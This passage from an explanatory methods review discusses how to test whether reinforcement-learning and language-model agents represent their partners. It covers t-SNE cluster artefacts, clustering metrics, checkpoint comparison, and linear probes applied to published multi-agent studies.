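To measure clustering, Grover and colleagues divided the average distance between embeddings of the same agent by the average distance between embeddings of different agents. A ratio below 1 means that the embeddings contain something specific to the agent. They calculated it in the original space and used PCA only for illustration. These are the results for unfamiliar agents:

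| Training | RoboSumo: distance ratio | RoboSumo: accuracy in predicting the outcome of a match | ParticleWorld: distance ratio | ParticleWorld: speaker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.86 | −17.75 |
| Identification | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.82 | −17.68 |
| Combined | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.85 | −17.20 |

A speaker without embeddings earned −18.99, so all three versions helped. But the version with the tightest clusters did not perform best in either environment. In RoboSumo, the combined version had the lowest ratio, but imitation predicted wins, losses and draws more accurately. In ParticleWorld, identification had the lowest ratio, but the combined version earned more. The differences are small, but they are a reason not to rank embeddings by how neat their clusters look.

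The RoboSumo team also trained new wrestlers that received their opponent's embedding as an extra input. Every wrestler learned to beat its five training opponents almost every time. Against five opponents it had never met, wrestlers with embeddings won more often than the one without. Performance fell when the researchers supplied the wrong opponent's embedding. It fell further when they supplied a vector of zeros, but this test is less informative because no real opponent has such an embedding.

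These wrestlers did worse when given another opponent's embedding, which supports the claim that they use the embeddings. A plot could not have supported that claim. The result still doesn't show what information in the embeddings they used. An embedding that identifies an opponent could reflect its strategy or merely its usual posture, since the observations include the positions of the opponent's body.

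Identification training also rewards clusters directly, so finding them afterwards mainly shows that the training worked. The imitation results are more informative because imitation training never compares different agents' embeddings, yet it still produced a ratio of 0.23.

*Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that builds in clusters even more explicitly. During training, the method periodically sorts teammates into a set number of groups by how they behave, then pulls the role vectors within a group together and pushes those of different groups apart. Distinct clusters in a plot of these vectors would therefore be weak evidence that the team had discovered distinct roles.

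### Why t-SNE hides the strength of clusters

With t-SNE, even the original vectors may be much less clustered than the plot suggests. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved this using the silhouette score. For each point, the score compares a, the average distance to other points in its own cluster, with b, the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster:

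s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all points runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the clusters are barely separate.

Suppose the cook's hidden states form two clusters, and any two vectors are 1 apart if they are in the same cluster and 3 apart if they are in different clusters. The silhouette score is (3 − 1) / 3, or about 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance increases the distance within clusters to √101, or about 10.05, and the distance between clusters to √109, or about 10.44. The silhouette score falls to (10.44 − 10.05) / 10.44, or about 0.04.

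Adding 100 to every squared distance between embeddings does not change the possible t-SNE plots. In the formula for the neighbour probabilities, it multiplies every exponential by exp(−100 / 2σ_i²), and this factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The probabilities and the perplexity therefore stay the same, and so does each layout's mismatch, which t-SNE tries to reduce.

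Bergam and colleagues generalised this argument. They showed that for any dataset with clusters, and any fraction of its silhouette score, there is another dataset with that lower score and the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity. A plot whose two clusters have the highest possible silhouette score can therefore come from data with almost no separation. For measurements of 2,638 blood cells, they constructed an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters and a nearly indistinguishable plot.

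Bergam and colleagues also proved that almost identical inputs can give very different t-SNE plots. Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the plot, but a large constant makes the distances nearly equal. For example, adding 10,000 to squared distances of 1 and 9 gives 10,001 and 10,009, which differ by less than 0.1%. t-SNE also ignores overall scale, so a researcher can then shrink all the distances until they are close to 1. Any two datasets treated this way become nearly identical, but each keeps its original plot. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%, and obtained strikingly different plots.

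A single point can also hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, though PCA was not affected. In so many dimensions, the average was the nearest neighbour of most points, so t-SNE gave it much of their neighbour probability. A researcher who adds the average embedding to the data as a reference point could cause the same problem.

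t-SNE also tends to hide outliers. In data on 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom were committing fraud, PCA mostly kept the fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else. An unusual partner could disappear into a crowd of ordinary ones in the same way.

Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, also support using t-SNE by showing that it will display the original clusters if they are round and far enough apart. A plot with no clusters is therefore evidence against very strong, round clusters in the data, but not against weaker ones, because other researchers have found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show.

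The property behind the proofs can also help. If each episode adds its own random details to the cook's hidden state, spread over many dimensions, the details of any two episodes are nearly at right angles. They therefore add about the same amount to every squared distance. Adding a constant to these distances doesn't change the t-SNE plot, so the plot can reveal groups that would otherwise be hard to see. The cook may well have distinct states for fast and slow partners in such a case, but the plot will make them look far more distinct than they are.

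Switching methods doesn't fully remove the problem. Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact equivalence, but Bergam and colleagues still found similar plots for data with very different silhouette scores. UMAP's plots of the blood cells and their impostor also looked alike, apart from the positions of the clusters.

### Clusters with another cause

Embeddings can form real, strong clusters that have nothing to do with modelling other agents. In *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets*, Villarrubia-Martin, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) trained three or four agents to set ticket prices for competing rail companies. Each agent condenses information about all the train services into one vector and uses it to choose prices. The researchers plotted these vectors with t-SNE, with one dot per time step, coloured by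 agent.

The agents occupied separate regions with little overlap, which Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues attribute to each agent having its own network. Networks that start from different random weights will generally use their dimensions differently, even if they learn the same thing, so the separation doesn't by itself show that each agent had developed its own view of its rivals. Two cooks trained separately would probably form two clusters even if both had learned only to track the number of onions. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues also mention that the agents receive different inputs, because none of them can see its rivals' ticket sales.

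Feeding the same observations to every agent's network could separate these explanations, because any remaining gap would come from the networks. Running untrained networks on the same observations would then show how much of the gap existed before training.

A second version of the plot, coloured by revenue, also has a pattern, with high-revenue and low-revenue dots in separate areas. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues cautiously suggest that the vectors encode how profitable the market is. But the agents' observations already include the revenue their own services have earned so far, so the vectors may simply copy that input.

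### Checking the clusters

The first check is to look for clusters in the original vectors, before projecting them. An algorithm such as k-means can group the cook's hidden states without using their colours. It repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, then moves each centre to the mean of its group. The researcher then reports the silhouette score for the original vectors. The score for the dots in a t-SNE plot is of little use because it can be close to 1 whatever the data.

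For t-SNE and UMAP, researchers can also check the neighbour probabilities before plotting. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, calculate what share of each point's neighbour weight goes to points with the same label. If an episode with a fast partner gives 0.8 of its weight to other fast-partner episodes, its precision is 0.8. Recall is the share of all points with the same label that count as neighbours. If precision is high but the plot has no clusters, the drawing step probably lost them. Precision no better than chance means the weights don't group points by label, so there are no such clusters to draw. Neither measure shows how strong the clusters are, because adding a constant to the squared distances doesn't change the weights.

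Next, the researcher compares the clusters with the known partner types. The adjusted Rand index does this by looking at every pair of episodes and counting the pairs that share both a cluster and a partner type. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance:

ARI = (observed pairs − expected pairs) / (maximum pairs − expected pairs)

Suppose k-means sorts 100 episodes into two clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Total |
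|---|---|---|---|
| Fast partner | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Slow partner | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A group of m episodes contains m(m − 1) / 2 pairs, so the four cells contain 990 + 10 + 10 + 990 = 2,000 pairs that share both partner type and cluster. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,450 share a partner type and 2,450 share a cluster. If clusters and types were unrelated, we would expect 2,450 × 2,450 / 4,950, or about 1,213, pairs to share both. The maximum is 2,450, so the index is (2,000 − 1,213) / (2,450 − 1,213), or 0.64. A perfect match would score 1, and an unrelated clustering about 0.

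The index can be low even when no cluster mixes the types. If the algorithm puts all 50 slow partners in one cluster but divides the fast ones into two clusters of 25, the index is only 0.75. The split may reflect a real difference among the fast partners, as with the ToMnet's wall-followers.

The index measures how well the clusters match the known groups, while the silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. In the example with distances of 10.05 and 10.44, an algorithm that joins the nearest vectors first would recover both groups exactly and score 1 on the index, although the silhouette score is only 0.04. Such data would support the claim that the hidden state carries information about the partner, but not that the cook has two sharply distinct states.

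To test whether an index of 0.64 could be due to chance, the researcher shuffles the partner labels many times and recalculates the index each time. The labels have to be shuffled among partners, not among episodes or time steps. Suppose five fast and five slow partners play 20 episodes each. Each partner has its own habits, such as leaving plates on the left, so its episodes may form a clump unrelated to speed. Shuffling labels across all 200 episodes mixes fast and slow labels within each clump, so the real labels will score far better than the shuffled ones even if speed plays no part. Shuffling labels among the ten partners makes the comparison fair because each clump keeps a single label, as it does in the real data.

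The study also needs enough partners, because their number limits how low the p-value can be. There are 252 ways to label five of ten partners as fast, and swapping "fast" and "slow" throughout leaves the index unchanged, so the lowest possible p-value is 2 / 252, or 0.8%. With three fast and three slow partners, it is 2 / 20, or 10%, however many episodes they play.

The researcher should then compare the same clusters with nuisance variables. If the index is 0.64 for partner speed but 0.80 for whether the kitchen has served more than six soups, the clusters correspond more closely to soup count. The researcher can repeat the clustering on episodes with the same soup count, time step and cook position to see whether the clusters still correspond to partner speed. If too few episodes match, the original data aren't enough to tell, and the researcher needs to run the matched-state test.

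Untrained copies of the network provide a baseline, as they do for attention. Their hidden states may cluster too, because onions still arrive at different rates with fast and slow partners. If the trained cook has an index of 0.64 and the untrained copies average 0.60, most of the clustering comes from the input and the network's design.

Finally, the researcher tests partners that weren't used to form the clusters, keeping the cluster centres fixed and assigning each new episode to the nearest one. Some of these partners should have unfamiliar combinations of traits, such as a fast partner that leaves plates where only slow partners did before. If its episodes fall in the cluster of slow partners, the clusters reflect where the plates are rather than how fast the partner works.

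## Following representations over time

Clusters that pass these checks describe one trained network at one point in its episodes. Researchers often want to claim more, such as that an agent works out what its partner is like, or that it has learned to do so. As evidence, they point to a series of plots in which the clusters move apart. The claims such a series can support depend on whether it follows a single episode, several episodes with the same partner, or training.

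### Three time scales

Within an episode, the network's weights stay fixed and only its hidden state changes. The cook's memory number starts at 0 with every partner. At each step it is multiplied by 0.9, and 0.1 is added if an onion lands in the pot. After ten steps it is 0.34 with a partner who delivers every second step and 0.10 with one who delivers every tenth. The difference comes entirely from what happened in those ten steps, which supports the claim that the agent is inferring something about its partner. Scoring a probe at each time step can measure how fast this happens. If the clusters are already separate at the first step, the agent hasn't inferred anything from behaviour, and its first observation probably reveals which partner it has.

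The claim across episodes is that the agent remembers its partner. This requires something to survive the end of the episode, such as a stored embedding or a hidden state that the designer doesn't reset. Many designers do reset it, and then a cook with fixed weights can't remember anyone. The start of a new episode, before the partner has acted, is the time to check for memory. If the cook's number carries over, it starts near 0.5 after an episode with the fast partner, and the cook fetches plates early. But the cook would do the same with a stranger, because the number depends on what happened in the last episode and doesn't identify the partner. A better test is to have the cook play with partner A, then with B, and then with either A or a stranger. A must look recognisably different from the stranger, because otherwise the cook couldn't use even a perfect memory at the first step.

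Across training, the weights themselves change, and the claim is that the agent has learned to infer. Suppose an early checkpoint multiplies the old value by 0.2 and adds 0.8 for an onion. Late in an episode, just after a delivery, the value is 0.83 with the fast partner and 0.80 with the slow one. A later checkpoint that uses 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.53 and 0.15 on the same two recordings. Since the input is identical, the wider gap must come from the change in weights. Iqbal and Sha's attention entropy curves also track changes over training, as do studies of how the arrangement of beliefs in hidden states changes between checkpoints.

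### Why separately fitted plots cannot be compared

Suppose a plot from one checkpoint puts the fast partner at (1, 0) and the slow partner at (0, 1), and a plot from the next checkpoint puts them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The second plot is the first rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise, so the partners are still √2, or about 1.41, apart, and the relation between them hasn't changed. But each dot has also moved by √2, and the fast partner now sits where the slow one used to be, which makes it look as if the cook has revised its view of both.

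The plotting method can produce a turn like this. PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive, and two directions with nearly equal variation can swap places after a tiny change in the data. t-SNE may start from random positions. Training can also produce the turn by rotating the hidden state and the next layer's weights together. The vectors themselves then move, but every action probability stays the same. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) states the general rule that researchers must remove any variability between plots that doesn't reflect the high-dimensional data.

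### Four ways to compare checkpoints

The simplest remedy is to fit one set of axes and use it for every plot. This works well within an episode, since all the vectors come from the same network. Across training, it can make clusters seem to emerge when the partners were already separated. If the researcher fits PCA to the final checkpoint, the axes are likely to be directions that matter at the end of training. An earlier checkpoint that separated the partners just as well along some other direction will then appear as a single blob. Fitting the axes to all checkpoints together reduces this bias, but the plots still omit everything outside the chosen directions and still include any rotation of the representations between checkpoints.

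Procrustes alignment removes the rotation. The researcher takes the vectors x_i from one checkpoint and y_i from another, for the same episodes, and finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises

Σ ‖R x_i − y_i‖²

In the example with two partners, the sum is 4 before alignment and 0 after a quarter-turn. Most versions also centre both sets and scale them to the same size. These versions therefore discard location, orientation and overall spread. If every distance between partners doubled during training, the aligned plots would show no change.

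Alignment works better on the original vectors than on finished t-SNE plots, which can differ in more than rotation, as Wang and colleagues found. It also needs a baseline. Forty random vectors of 128 numbers are all roughly the same distance apart, so a rotation can bring two unrelated sets of them quite close together. Aligning the checkpoints again with the episodes shuffled shows how much agreement arises by chance.

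A joint projection puts the vectors from all checkpoints into one dataset and lays them out once. Vectors from different checkpoints may lie far apart just because the weights have changed, in which case each checkpoint forms a separate cluster. Some methods add links between checkpoints to prevent this. *NeuroMapper* (2022), a tool for watching image classifiers train, uses a version of UMAP that aligns each image's position in neighbouring epochs (passes through the training data). *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019) links each hidden unit to itself at other epochs. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) extends this to recurrent networks by also linking each unit to itself at other time steps.

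The links make the paths smoother, so a sudden reorganisation may look gradual. In the two PHATE methods, each dot is a hidden unit, so a cluster is a group of units that respond alike and does not directly show which partners the network treats alike. Xie and colleagues also rescale each unit's activity to the same mean and spread at every step and epoch, which discards any change in the unit's overall activity.

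The fourth option is to skip the plot and compute a similarity score. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first calculates how similar each pair of episodes is at one checkpoint, as the dot product K_ij of their centred vectors. It does the same at another checkpoint to get L_ij, then compares the two tables:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and overall scale. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) applies it at every saved checkpoint of a family of language models to track how closely the models resemble brain activity. The checkpoints are closer together early in training, which helps catch fast early changes.

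CKA doesn't show which episodes changed, and large sources of variation dominate it. Suppose 97% of the variation in the cook's hidden state reflects its position and 3% reflects its partner's speed, and the two are uncorrelated. A checkpoint that keeps the position but loses all information about the speed still scores 0.9995 against the original. A high score can't rule out a complete loss of information about the partner unless the researcher removes the variation in position by using matched states.

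Two newer methods detect other kinds of change. *TopoAlign* (2026) argues that measures based on neighbours and clusters capture little of the vectors' overall organisation, and compares graphs of their shape instead. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) learns a shared set of features from several checkpoints of a language model and identifies which emerge, persist or disappear. It studies linguistic features, but a researcher could track a feature that responds to a partner's speed in the same way.

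### Three false signs of learning

Even with perfectly aligned plots, clusters can appear during training for reasons unrelated to partners.

An agent visits different states as its policy improves. Early in training, a cook wanders about and serves nothing, but later it moves between the stove and the serving hatch. If the researcher records new episodes at every checkpoint, the later hidden states may form clusters only because the cook now spends its time in a few places.

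The remedy is to record episodes with known partners once, then feed the same observations in the same order to every checkpoint. The researcher saves the hidden states and ignores the actions each network would have chosen. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use the same idea for agents that play video games, with 50 fixed inputs taken from both untrained and trained agents. When they repeated the analysis in Breakout with newly generated inputs, the overall pattern was the same, but the size of some changes differed partway through training for two of the four learning algorithms.

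Their agents receive four consecutive frames at a time and have no memory beyond those frames, so separate inputs are enough. An agent with a recurrent memory needs whole episodes from the first step. The recordings should come from early, middle and late checkpoints, since a network may respond oddly to a style of play it has never produced. If the cook learns to turn towards its partner more often, it will gather more information in its own episodes, but a frozen set won't show this progress because it replays someone else's episodes. Comparing replayed with newly recorded episodes can reveal it.

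Consecutive steps form threads in the plot, which can also be mistaken for learning. With only one episode per partner, each thread has its own colour, so the partners seem to be separated in the plot. The researcher should therefore plot one point per episode, using many episodes with each partner. To follow change within an episode, the researcher can draw a separate panel for each chosen time step, again with one point per episode.

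Task phase can also separate the points, because a cook's hidden state while filling pots will usually differ from its hidden state while serving, whoever the partner is. Comparing points from the same time step removes much of this difference. Matching on soup count as well accounts for fast partners, with whom serving starts earlier.

### M2I2's seeking and battle phases

*M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) has a good example of a plot that shows phase. The method trains teams to communicate. Each agent shares part of what it observes, and an encoder turns the messages an agent receives into a vector that its policy uses. On one StarCraft II map, a scout called an Overseer and two fighters called Roaches must find and kill four enemy Reapers, and only the Overseer knows where the enemies are.

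Sun and colleagues plotted the encoder's vectors with t-SNE, using darker dots for later time steps. The vectors from the seeking phase lie far from those from the battle phase, and the researchers take this separation as a sign of the model's "nuanced understanding of the environment".

The plot suggests that the vectors differ between early and late steps. But the messages differ too, because during a battle they contain information about nearby enemies and changing health values, so an untrained encoder might also separate the phases. The encoder also has a recurrent layer, so its vectors could simply reflect how much time has passed. One of the training losses trains the encoder to produce vectors from which a decoder can reconstruct the full state of the game, so the vectors should be expected to contain information about the phase.

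None of this concerns teammates, and colouring the dots by teammate would have helped little. The three agents train together and keep the same policies, so their goals and habits don't vary from one episode to the next. It would be more useful to colour the dots by a teammate's next action, with all the dots taken from the same phase and time step.

Even that might miss what the encoder has learned. A second loss trains it to produce vectors from which another network can predict every agent's action, but this network receives two consecutive vectors. The action may therefore show in the change from one vector to the next, which a plot of single vectors doesn't display. Sun and colleagues report that this loss falls quickly during training, which is more relevant evidence than the t-SNE plot. It still needs a baseline, because the phase alone is often enough to guess whether agents are moving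 (while seeking) or attacking (in battle).

Performance also fell in an ablation on three maps that removed the action-prediction loss from a simplified version of the method. Learning to predict teammates' actions therefore seems to help the team, but this result does not show whether an agent uses those predictions when it acts.

### Attention-oriented metrics in Pong

Researchers have followed what agents respond to during training since at least 2017, when *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* visually compared saliency maps from checkpoints ten million frames apart. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) replaced visual comparison with numerical metrics based on relevance maps. To make these maps, the method works backwards from the network's output to the pixels, dividing each unit's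 relevance among the units that contributed to it. Despite their name, the metrics don't use attention weights, and the agents have no attention layers.

The main metric adds up the relevance of each object on the screen, such as a ball or a paddle, over 150 frames. It uses only the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the relevance for the output. A second metric counts neurons that respond to a particular combination of objects, such as a ball and the opponent's paddle.

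The agents learned one of three versions of Pong:

- The standard game has one ball, and the agent gains or loses a point when a player misses it.
- The distractor version adds a second ball that never brings any reward.
- The dual version also has a second ball, which passes through the opponent. The agent gains a point for hitting it and loses one for missing it.

The researchers trained 50 agents on each version. Agents in the first two versions gave most relevance to the original ball, while agents in the dual version slightly favoured the second one. To check this against behaviour, they set up 100 situations in which both balls arrived at the same moment, too far apart for the agent to hit both. Agents generally chose the ball to which they gave more relevance. Agents trained with the distractor still gave it some relevance and sometimes hit it.

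The 2025 study used the fixed inputs to follow ten agents per version through training. Relevance shifted from the displayed scores to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and finally to the agent's own paddle. Play improved at the same time as the last shift. After training, the separation between the profiles of the distractor and dual agents was 0.97, where 1 is complete separation. The p-value of 0.01 is the lowest possible with the 99 random shuffles used, so it understates the strength of the result. Three other saliency methods reproduced the final pattern.

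The agents could reach the third stage by learning to use the opponent's paddle as a second indicator of the ball's height, without representing an opponent at all. The opponent is a fixed program that moves its paddle to the height of the original ball, and it can move exactly as fast as the ball moves up or down, so the two heights stay close. A researcher could test this explanation by training agents against an opponent that moves independently of the ball and seeing whether the third stage disappears.

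The choice of ball tests the part of the claim that concerns balls, but there is no similar test for the opponent's paddle. The 2024 study's test of the displayed scores could serve as a model. Agents in the dual version gave more relevance to the scores, so the study presented the same 100 situations with every combination of scores. The scores changed which ball the agents chose. One group mostly hit the original ball until its own score approached 40, then switched to the second ball, although the balls were moving exactly as before. Redrawing the opponent's paddle at different heights, with everything else unchanged, would show in the same way whether agents use it.

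In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues used the training curves to predict a weakness. Agents trained with two of the algorithms came to give about 60% of their relevance to the bricks, compared with about 20% for the other two. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the first group lost almost all their reward and the second group lost almost none. Changing the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on either group. This test is much stronger evidence than a description of the curves, because its result could have contradicted the prediction.

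### ToM2Vec and changing estimates of a partner

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, studied change within an episode in a language-model agent. Before it reasons about its next move, the agent generates ten vectors that should summarise what its partner is thinking. During training, the partner is a copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, and writes out its reasoning. The method divides that text into eight parts, takes the hidden state at the middle of each, and adds the hidden states at the start and end. The agent sees only its own information and learns to produce ten vectors that point in the same directions as these:

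loss = 1 − (1/10) Σ cos(predicted vector k, partner's vector k)

The loss does not reward doing well in the game, but training still raised the average score in Overcooked from 94.7 to 106.7. An agent given the partner's actual intentions scored 117.7. Training also improved scores with partners based on other models.

A higher score doesn't show what the vectors contain, so Sivakumaran and colleagues asked the agent three kinds of multiple-choice questions, 300 of each kind. Every question had six options, so random guessing would be right about 16.7% of the time.

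| Question about the partner | Untrained model | Best other method | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it believe the agent is trying to do? | 41.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| What is it trying to do? | 53.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| What will it do next? | 55.3% | 61.3% | 64.0% |

Each percentage has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the gains over the untrained model are probably real, but the leads of 2.0 and 2.7 points over the best other method could easily be due to chance. Training also changed the model's weights, which means the better answers may not come from the vectors. Giving the trained model vectors from a different moment of the game would show whether its better answers depend on them.

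Another test measured the perplexity of the partner's true reasoning, meaning how surprising that text is to a model. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicts every word with certainty. Perplexity was 1.41 with vectors derived from the partner's real situation, 1.70 with vectors from a different kitchen, and 1.61 with vectors from a situation in which the partner wanted to sabotage the team. The real situation gave the lowest value in 98.6% of cases. Only the sabotage condition changes the partner's intention, since a different kitchen changes what any partner would think about. The vectors also come from the partner's own information, which the agent doesn't have during play, so the result shows that such vectors can carry the partner's reasoning but not that the agent can infer it.

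The test of revision over time is more direct. The partner started midway between onions to the west and dishes to the east. The researchers collected five pieces of reasoning from a partner that wanted onions and five from one that wanted dishes. They then moved the partner one step at a time, let the agent produce new vectors after each step, and measured the perplexity of both sets of reasoning. As the partner moved east, perplexity fell for the reasoning about dishes and rose for the reasoning about onions. Moving west had the opposite effect.

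We would expect this pattern from an agent that updates its estimate as evidence arrives. The pattern concerns only the partner's intention, since the partner's beliefs never change. A simple rule that partners want whatever is nearest would also produce it. To rule out this explanation, the researcher could compare two histories that end on the same square, just east of the middle. In one, the partner has come from the middle, and in the other it has gone further east and turned back. An agent that follows the partner's intention should expect dishes more strongly in the first case, while one that uses only position should treat both alike. A partner that switches goals halfway through an episode would provide a harder test. The researcher should run the same tests on the untrained model, because it may also revise its expectations when given a list of the partner's moves.

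Sivakumaran and colleagues also ran a version of the Sally-Anne test with eight cupboards. One player stores three ingredients and leaves, a second player moves them, and an observing agent has to say where the first player will look. ToM2Vec was right in 88% of cases, compared with 74% for the untrained model. Taking the most common of three answers sampled from the untrained model also gave 88%. Both the untrained model and ToM2Vec scored 88% on where the ingredients really were, so the gain didn't come from following events better. But because the second player always moves the ingredients unseen, an agent can answer correctly every time by assuming that players return to where they last put something.

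The negotiation results need the most caution. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%, and the main text calls the improvement over every other method significant. But the appendix reports that none of the five comparisons is significant, with p-values between 0.078 and 0.607.

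## Decoding partner properties and testing whether they are used

A linear probe can test whether an agent's hidden state contains information about a property of its partner. Testing whether the agent acts on that information requires an intervention.

### Training and judging a linear probe

To decode a partner's speed, the researcher records the cook's hidden state h at the same time step in many episodes and labels each one "fast" or "slow". The probe turns a weighted sum of the numbers in h into a probability:

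P(fast) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels more probable, while the cook's network stays frozen. For the toy cook, whose memory is a single number, w = 20 and b = −6 would work. A memory of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.98 that the partner is fast, and a memory of 0.1 gives 0.02.

The researcher has to put each episode entirely into the probe's training set or its test set, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognising the episode. Each partner also has to appear in only one of the two sets, since the probe could learn partners' individual habits. With five fast and five slow partners, the researcher can train the probe on four of each, test it on the remaining two, and repeat this until every partner has been in the test set.

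A probe's accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 80% of the test episodes have fast partners, a probe that always answers "fast" is also 80% accurate, so the probe has to be more accurate than always guessing the most common class.

A probe on the agent's activations also has to beat the same kind of probe trained on the raw observation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) made this comparison for language models that played repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. A linear predictor that saw only the information in the prompt did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. It stayed near chance on the opponent's type, which is not a simple weighted sum of past moves. The language model had therefore computed some of the information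 about the opponent's type, but may have added little to the information about action frequencies. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a comparison, for an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, to check that its probes weren't working out the agent's plans themselves. For an agent with memory, the baseline should receive the recent history as well as the current observation.

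An untrained copy of the network provides another baseline, as it does for clusters.

Finally, the researcher can give each partner a random label and train the probe again. Its accuracy should fall to chance on partners that were not in the training data. If it is still accurate on new episodes with familiar partners, it has learned to distinguish individual partners, and its success with the real labels may have the same cause. This is a version of the control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 for linguistic probes.

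### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, used probes on agents that learned from reward alongside other learning agents. Three agents had to cover three landmarks on a plane without colliding, and all three did best when each went to a different landmark. Each agent observed 14 numbers, which gave its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory.

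After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded another 4,000, each 25 steps long. They trained a separate probe for each step to predict which landmark each agent would cover at the end, and tested it on a random quarter of the episodes. They compared probes on both hidden layers with probes on the observation and the network's output.

Probes on the first hidden layer predicted another agent's final landmark with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy rose during the episode. Probes on the observation and the second hidden layer were less accurate, and probes on the output did no better than chance. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned a transformation that makes the others' goals explicit.

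The comparison with the observation supports part of this. The hidden layer receives no information beyond the observation, so it must have put the information into a form that a linear probe can use more easily. But a layer with random weights might produce some of the same improvement, and the study reports no results for an untrained network, so the evidence doesn't justify the word "learned".

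The 33% baseline may also be too low. A probe predicted an agent's own final landmark better than the other agents', so the hidden state contains the agent's plan. If each agent goes to a different landmark, knowing that this agent is heading for landmark 1 leaves only two options for its partner. The agent's own plan could therefore account for accuracy of up to 50% without any information about the partner. Comparing only episodes in which the agent ends at the same landmark would remove this advantage.

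The probes on the landmark agents also beat chance at the first step. These agents have no memory and can't have watched anyone by then, so the early predictions must come from the layout, perhaps because agents tend to end up at landmarks near where they start. By contrast, probes on the Overcooked agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues started at chance and improved as the agents saw more of their partners. "The hidden state helps predict where the partner will end up" describes the landmark result better than "the agent has read its partner's intention".

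The decoding figures come from agents trained with a variant of the method, because agents trained in the ordinary way had favourite landmarks, which was a confound. In one training run, the three agents covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes, and the researchers recorded which agent went to which landmark in those episodes. They then paired each agent with two scripted partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. They called these partners "Sheldon" agents, after a television character who insists on his own seat.

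| Agent | Landmark | Took it with trained partners (share of counted episodes) | Team covered all three when only this one was free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 74% | 65% |
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 99% | 78% |

Agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the counted episodes. A probe that ignores the hidden state and always outputs "landmark 3" would therefore predict agent 3's goal almost perfectly, and agents 1 and 2 did not need to infer that goal.

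Tests with scripted partners showed the same habit in behaviour. Agent 3's team succeeded 78% of the time when landmark 3 was free, but only 5% of the time when agent 3 had to go to landmark 1 and 2% when it had to go to landmark 2. An agent that used its partners' goals would have gone to whichever landmark they left free. The other runs showed a similar pattern.

To get meaningful decoding results, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents in every episode, so an agent could no longer assume that a given position in its observation belonged to a partner with a particular habit. Agents trained this way did about as well with scripted partners as with trained ones. Two other remedies worked less well. Giving all agents one shared network helped with scripted partners but made teams of trained agents much worse. Training several alternative policies for each agent helped trained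 teams but did not fix the problem with scripted partners.

This study therefore does not show that agents knew their partners' goals and failed to act on them. The 50–70% accuracy comes from the shuffled agents, which adapted well, while the 5% and 2% figures come from the ordinary agents. Even for the shuffled agents, no experiment changed the hidden state to test whether they use the information about their partners' goals. They may simply go to the landmark that no other agent is near.

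### Ablation, steering and patching

An agent can carry information that never affects what it does. Suppose the cook's hidden state has two numbers, s for the partner's speed and p for how full the pot is, and the score for fetching a plate is 0 × s + 3 × p. A probe can decode the partner's speed perfectly from s, but changing s doesn't change the score. Unused information like this may be a copy of the input or a by-product of another computation.

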